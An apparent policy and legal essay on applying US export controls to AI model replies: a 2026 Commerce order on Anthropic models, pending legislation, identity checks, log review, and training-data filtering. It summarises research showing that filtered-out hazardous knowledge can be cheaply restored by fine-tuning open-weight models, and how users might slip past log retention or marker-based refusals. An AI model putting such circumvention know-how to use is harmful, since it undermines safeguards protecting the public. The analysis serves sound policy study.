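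The order went well beyond the countries covered by section 744.22. It applied to every foreign person, so even a Canadian lawyer needed permission. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd and notes that the letter didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would enable. Mayer Brown says these grounds had never been used worldwide before, but accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services.

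The order also treated access to a model as an export. But Commerce had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says companies relied widely on those opinions. The department still had all three on its website in June.

Commerce might answer that access can reveal the model itself through *distillation*, which means training a new model on a vast number of the original's replies. A good response, from the Harvard Law Review, is that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. The comparison doesn't help employees who handle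 the weights directly, since they probably do receive controlled technology if the weights are controlled.

Commerce also had to show that the model was technology, which the statute defines as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't name that item. Rozenshtein offers a theory that would avoid this problem by treating the dangerous output, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as the controlled technology. The government could then defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, provided the company's filters couldn't keep such outputs from foreign users, so the ban's legality would depend partly on how well the filters worked.

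Harvard Law Review objects that the letter named the two models and didn't mention individual outputs. Replies that nobody has requested yet are also only potential releases, which Commerce has said don't count. These are good objections to the letter, but they don't defeat the institute's argument, which is about replies a user has already received. A lawyer could think the June order was unlawful and still advise Anthropic that sending torpedo instructions to São Paulo would be an export.

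Commerce could have chosen a more conventional method. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control in 0Y521, the list's temporary holding category, with technical parameters so every developer could tell which models it covered. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but under a different statute, the one that protects informational materials.

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Legion argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the 2018 export statute, among other claims, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the suit after the government restored foreign access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer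 Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. The court therefore did not decide whether access to a model is an export.

A policy change can interrupt this kind of lawsuit even if the plaintiff wants to continue. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas describes a constitutional challenge to the ITAR's control of files for 3D-printed guns in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023). In 2021 the government asked the court to dismiss the claims as moot because the State Department no longer controlled the files under the ITAR.

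### Congress and the November rule

Critics of the June order also point to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. The House of Representatives passed it 369 to 22 in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The critics argue that Congress would have no reason to grant this power if the department already had it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that the 2018 statute doesn't "explicitly address" remote access.

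The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) might not cover chatbots. It applies to access through "Infrastructure as a Service", which means renting basic resources such as processors and storage to run one's own software, whereas a chatbot is a finished application. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that this definition of cloud services is too narrow even for controlling chips. The Senate text also covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only users connected with certain countries of concern. Freshfields describes a broader version, apparently the one the House passed, which covers access over any network connection, including the internet.

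The Remote Access Security Act was still waiting for a Senate vote on 30 July, when Freshfields thought it might pass as part of the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three other bills, all on chip exports, to the defence bill. These appear to be the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts, which Chow (2026) discusses in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The Remote Access Security Act therefore still seemed to be waiting in the Senate in early December.

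Commerce now also regulates some remote access through the supply of chips. Since 19 November, a Bureau of Industry and Security rule has required a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The licence applies to the chips, so the rule doesn't have to treat the remote user's access as an export. This is a more conventional theory than the one in the June letter. The rule's summary lists new controls on data centres, licence requirements for five more countries, changes for chip manufacturers and the formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule. None of these concerns what a model writes, so the case for controlling replies still depends on the older definitions of technical data and technology.

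### The developer's trilemma

The Law Reform Institute describes the resulting problem as a trilemma. A developer can't reliably determine the export status of each reply in real time. It can't block everything the control lists cover without crippling the model. And it can't safely deploy the model without controls, because it may be legally responsible for what the model writes.

A developer can do something between these extremes. It might use a classifier for a few sensitive subjects, such as nuclear weapons, and accept the false alarms there. It might also offer its most capable engineering tools only to customers whose nationality it has checked. These measures would reduce the number of unlicensed exports but not eliminate them, and strict liability has no exception for a small number of violations. The trilemma is therefore most severe if the law requires developers to prevent every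 unlicensed export.

The institute proposes that the government drop that demand, because it thinks no filter could meet a zero-failure standard for all controlled data. It suggests stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for broad categories of dual-use items. This could work through the earlier formula for a filter's cut-off, 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If officials set *k* at 999 for torpedo guidance and at 4 for greenhouse heaters, the cut-offs would be 0.1% and 20%. The filter would then block a message with a 5% chance of being prohibited if it concerned torpedo guidance, but allow it if it concerned heaters.

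This is a sensible way to set priorities, but someone would have to decide which technologies belong in the strict group. A ranking based on immediate danger would put explosives near the top and manufacturing know-how near the bottom, so the standard might be most lenient on know-how, which the Pentagon's 1976 task force would have treated strictly.

Any flexibility also needs to be written into the regulations. If officials only promise to overlook occasional misses, each miss is still a violation, and a later administration could decide to enforce the rule. A licence exception would better protect developers that meet a stated standard. It would be easier to create under the EAR, which already have many exceptions, than under the stricter ITAR.

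### What foreign models can already write

The institute also wants the government to consider what foreign models can do. If American chatbots refuse ordinary engineering questions while Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot answer them, American companies lose customers without making the country safer. The EAR's *foreign availability* provisions already address this problem for goods by letting the Bureau of Industry and Security remove or relax a control when a comparable item is available from abroad. But the bureau has to assess one item at a time, and a foreign model could produce information controlled under hundreds of entries. Each control remains in force until the bureau acts, even if a Chinese model provides the same information.

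A fair comparison would also have to consider each technique separately. A foreign model that explains techniques A, B and C for making product X hasn't made available D and E, which are needed to make X run above 400 MHz. A model that describes D confidently but incorrectly hasn't made it available either. Officials would need experts to check the foreign model's answers against real controlled information, subject by subject, and to repeat the work as new models appeared.

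Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distillation, which means extracting its models' abilities by querying them systematically. If a foreign model learned technique D from an American model's replies, counting D as available abroad would let earlier unlicensed exports justify later ones. The bureau might still decide that controlling D no longer served a purpose, since refusing to repeat it wouldn't undo the disclosure. But before relaxing controls on techniques that hadn't yet leaked, the bureau would have a reason to ask how the foreign model learned D.

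## Controls on users, deployments and training data

A developer that can't determine the export status of every reply can try to control who uses the model or what data it is trained on. Controls on users provide some of the information about the reader that a text filter lacks.

### Checking who the user is

Anthropic couldn't identify its foreign users when the June 2026 order arrived because its sign-up form didn't ask for nationality, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank. Anthropic could see each user's IP address, which gives a rough location, but a commercial virtual private network can make a user in Moscow appear to be in Ohio. Even accurate locations wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. The institute calls compliance "completely impossible". That was probably true on the night the order arrived, but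 a company with several months to prepare could ask users for their passports.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks that the company is introducing for a few uses. An individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These checks help confirm who a user is, but they don't necessarily establish citizenship. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most American states don't show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them.

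A passport may not show whether a user can lawfully receive export-controlled technical data. A chemist in Ohio with Brazilian and Norwegian citizenship could show only her Brazilian passport, which wouldn't reveal her Norwegian citizenship, though that also counts under the ITAR. If she later became a permanent resident of the United States, a system that relied on the same passport would refuse her information she could lawfully receive.

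Nationality is also of limited use by itself. If the five cases of the dorrin valve are equally common, a filter that reads only the paragraph gets at least two of the five wrong. Adding only the reader's nationality doesn't lower that minimum. The filter still can't distinguish the Canadian asking about the heater from the Canadian asking about the torpedo, so it gets one of them wrong. It also treats all three Russians alike, although at least one of them needs authorisation and at least one doesn't. If the filter also has information on which valve the paragraph describes, the minimum falls to one. It reaches zero only if the filter also has information on whether the paragraph is already public, and somebody has settled the dispute over websites.

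Users give up some privacy when they go through identity checks. Gizmodo reported that researchers found Persona, which runs Anthropic's checks, comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists, and that the chat service Discord then dropped its plan to use Persona. The checks also can't stop a verified American from forwarding a reply abroad, though they do give investigators the user's name.

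### Approved organisations and US-only services

Commerce first loosened the June order by approving organisations instead of checking individuals. Its letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations operate and defend critical infrastructure. In Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, calls the recipients "trusted partners". Mayer Brown notes that the letter didn't change the licence requirement for Fable 5.

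Officials who approve an organisation know something about its purpose in using the model and whom to call if something goes wrong. A power company, for example, has an obvious reason to look for flaws in its own software. But the approval doesn't establish any employee's nationality, and the letter made nationality irrelevant only for Commerce's licence on this model. If Mythos 5 wrote the torpedo valve instructions for a Brazilian at an approved company, and the reply counted as an export, the State Department would still have to authorise it.

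Restricting access to listed users disadvantages everyone else. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on the same day, at the government's request, and reportedly received approval for a broad launch on 8 July. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that secret rules would let a president give early access to one political party and deny it to the other, though it doesn't claim that this has happened. The complaint about secrecy is harder to dismiss, since Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the government still hadn't published its framework for such releases by mid-October. Conner wrote both articles, so they aren't independent criticisms, but *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, also lists exclusion as a consequence of restricting access.

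An approved organisation still has to decide which of its people can use the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the June order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers' customers to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality. A defence contractor could go further and run a separate copy of a model only for *US persons*, roughly citizens and permanent residents.

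In the earlier example, 980 of the 1,000 people asking for a torpedo manual were Americans in the United States. If their employer had verified everyone's status and given accounts only to those 980, the service could supply the manual on every request without a content filter, and there would be no misses or false alarms.

The contractor would have to pay for separate servers, and any administrator able to read the conversations would also have to be a US person. Foreign colleagues could not use the tool, even for help with a spreadsheet. The arrangement would not stop an employee from pasting an answer into an email to a foreign supplier, and it would not help with a chatbot open to the public.

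### Controls on a laboratory's own staff

AI laboratories can also restrict which of their own employees see controlled information. A *technology control plan* is a written procedure for doing this, and defence contractors, chipmakers and universities have used them for decades. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) lists the elements that the Bureau of Industry and Security looks for in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

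An aircraft company can log who opened which drawing, but a laboratory would have to change this usual approach because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. The article therefore recommends logging employees' prompts and the model's outputs. Such logging matters more inside a laboratory than outside it, because unreleased models are often more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards.

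Through the plan, the company learns each employee's nationality, foreign ties and need for access. Just Security suggests matching the screening to the harm an employee could do. For most staff, the company would check only their status and whether they appear on government lists. It would also ask people who query unreleased models or run weapons-related tests about their foreign travel, contacts and business interests. The few who could copy the model's weights or disable its safeguards would face the closest scrutiny.

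Laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so this could be burdensome. According to CSET, about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated in 2023. Each licence application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until officials decide. The government's policy under the ITAR is to deny licences for Chinese nationals, so a laboratory may have to exclude some staff from tests designed to draw out weapons information. California law also gives job candidates the right to request copies of certain background reports. An expert on economic espionage told the Senate that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence.

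These plans depend on the employer's authority over its staff, who sign agreements, attend training and can lose their jobs. A member of the public may have given a chatbot provider only an email address. Interviewing 100 million users for ten minutes each would take nearly 17 million hours.

### Reviewing logs and closing accounts

Logs show a user's history, and some log review doesn't require reading the text. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) describe anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour such as a login from an unexpected country or suspicious downloads a week before someone leaves an employer. They caution that it still lacks the good records of normal behaviour it needs to avoid false alarms.

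A user can spread questions over a longer period than a company keeps its records. Someone who asks about a different one of product X's five techniques every two weeks needs eight weeks to cover them all. By then, a company that deletes records after 30 days will have deleted the first two conversations. Keeping records for longer would help, but the company would then hold more of every user's private questions.

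Anthropic may ban an account for repeated violations of its rules, and the user can appeal. A ban can't retrieve information already given in earlier replies, and the user can open another account, though an identity check makes that harder. The logs may be most useful to the company after a violation, because they contain the records it needs for a voluntary disclosure to the government.

### Removing knowledge before training

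A model can't recall what it never learned, so filtering controlled data out of its training set makes the user's nationality matter much less. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on biology that could contribute to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

A keyword list flagged documents with at least two suspect terms. For the strictest version, the researchers deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training data and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. For a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage, and the researchers deleted only about 5% of that stage. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

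The filtered models did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, with no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. They also resisted *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a chosen subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the missing biology. They resisted it more than ten times as much as models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it. But the filtered models answered well when the researchers included a passage containing the answer in the prompt. An agent with web search could find such a passage itself.

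Deleting whole documents from training data also removes harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they deleted whole documents, the equivalent figure was only about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

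Removing sensitive knowledge from a model also takes it away from lawful users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep the sensitive material in a separate database and give the model access to it only when serving trusted users. This would suit export control well, because an expert could classify each document once, in advance, instead of classifying every reply. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a different compromise: the model keeps the knowledge but refuses to use it unless the company's software adds a marker at the start of the reply. This method works only if users cannot add the marker themselves.

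*Position* (2026) objects on political grounds that methods for removing dangerous knowledge would work equally well for removing facts a government dislikes. If someone filters a public dataset, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

### Why engineering is harder to remove

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works best on precise facts that come from a small share of the documents. Some controlled engineering knowledge fits that description. If a technique for making a controlled product appears only in three leaked manuals, a developer can delete the manuals and lose very little else.

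There may not be much export-controlled technical data to delete from a training set. A manufacturer's well-kept secrets aren't in it, and openly published technology is mostly outside the EAR. That leaves mainly leaked documents, and technical data that somebody posted online without the approval the ITAR may require.

The larger problem is that a model could work out technique D from public metallurgy. To prevent that, the developer would have to remove the metallurgy from the training data, and bridge builders and toolmakers need it too. In the earlier example of the leaking heater valve, the AI agent found the controlled collar angle by simulation. No document contained the angle, so no data filter could have removed it. A model that knew too little geometry and fluid mechanics to run the simulation would be useless for ordinary plumbing too.

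Keyword filtering discards more training data as the number of subjects grows. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list covered one area of biology and matched 8.4% of the main training documents. Ten equally broad lists would match 84% if they didn't overlap. Real lists would overlap, and removing single tokens discards less text than removing whole documents, but a filter for export-controlled data would have 31 control-list headings to cover.

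### Controlling the data itself

Governments could also restrict hazardous data before any AI developer obtains it. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for new data on pathogens. The table simplifies their definitions.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered below, which includes nearly all biological data | None |
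| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species or avoid detection | Verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect humans more contagious or severe | Approval of each use |
| 4 | How variants of possible pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural ones | Screening in advance |

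At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to the data in a secure computing environment, and only results that had passed a check could leave. An independent board would write the rules, with guaranteed response times and a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want definitions clear enough for scientists to apply with little personal judgement. This would be a considerable improvement on the ITAR, where people argue over what is "required".

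The secure environments would be expensive, and the scheme would need other countries to adopt similar rules. It also depends on models needing closely related data to gain a dangerous ability. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the same things from ordinary genetic sequences. A similar scheme for engineering would have this problem from the start, because so much can be worked out from textbooks.

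### Models that anyone can download

Identity checks, approved lists, control plans and log reviews work only if the developer controls access to the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on a private computer, without an account or logs that the developer can see. They can also remove any filter, and the developer can't recall the copies. The only protection that remains is that the model lacks whatever was left out of its training data, and the user can try to add that by fine-tuning.

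Fine-tuning can cheaply undo the filtering of a model's training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of specialised biology models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger models lost more of their ability to predict viral proteins, and kept their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing viruses restored nearly all of the lost ability. For the largest model, the computing time cost between $47 and $79. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

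Developers can make fine-tuning harder. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. With both methods, a model with 1 billion parameters needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did with filtering alone. If the same factor applied to Maiwald and colleagues' largest model, which is only a guess, the cost would rise from about $80 to $1,600, which a weapons programme could easily afford.

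These estimates assume that the user already has suitable text for fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues think assembling it could be the main obstacle, and note that the biology datasets and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create. This is the best argument for controlling hazardous data as well as filtering it, since a cheap fine-tuning method is useless without the data.

A user who wants to restore an unpublished export-controlled technique to a model by fine-tuning needs documents that describe it, and anyone who has those can simply read them. But if the developer removed public metallurgy from the training data to stop the model from working out the technique, the user can restore the metallurgy with library textbooks.
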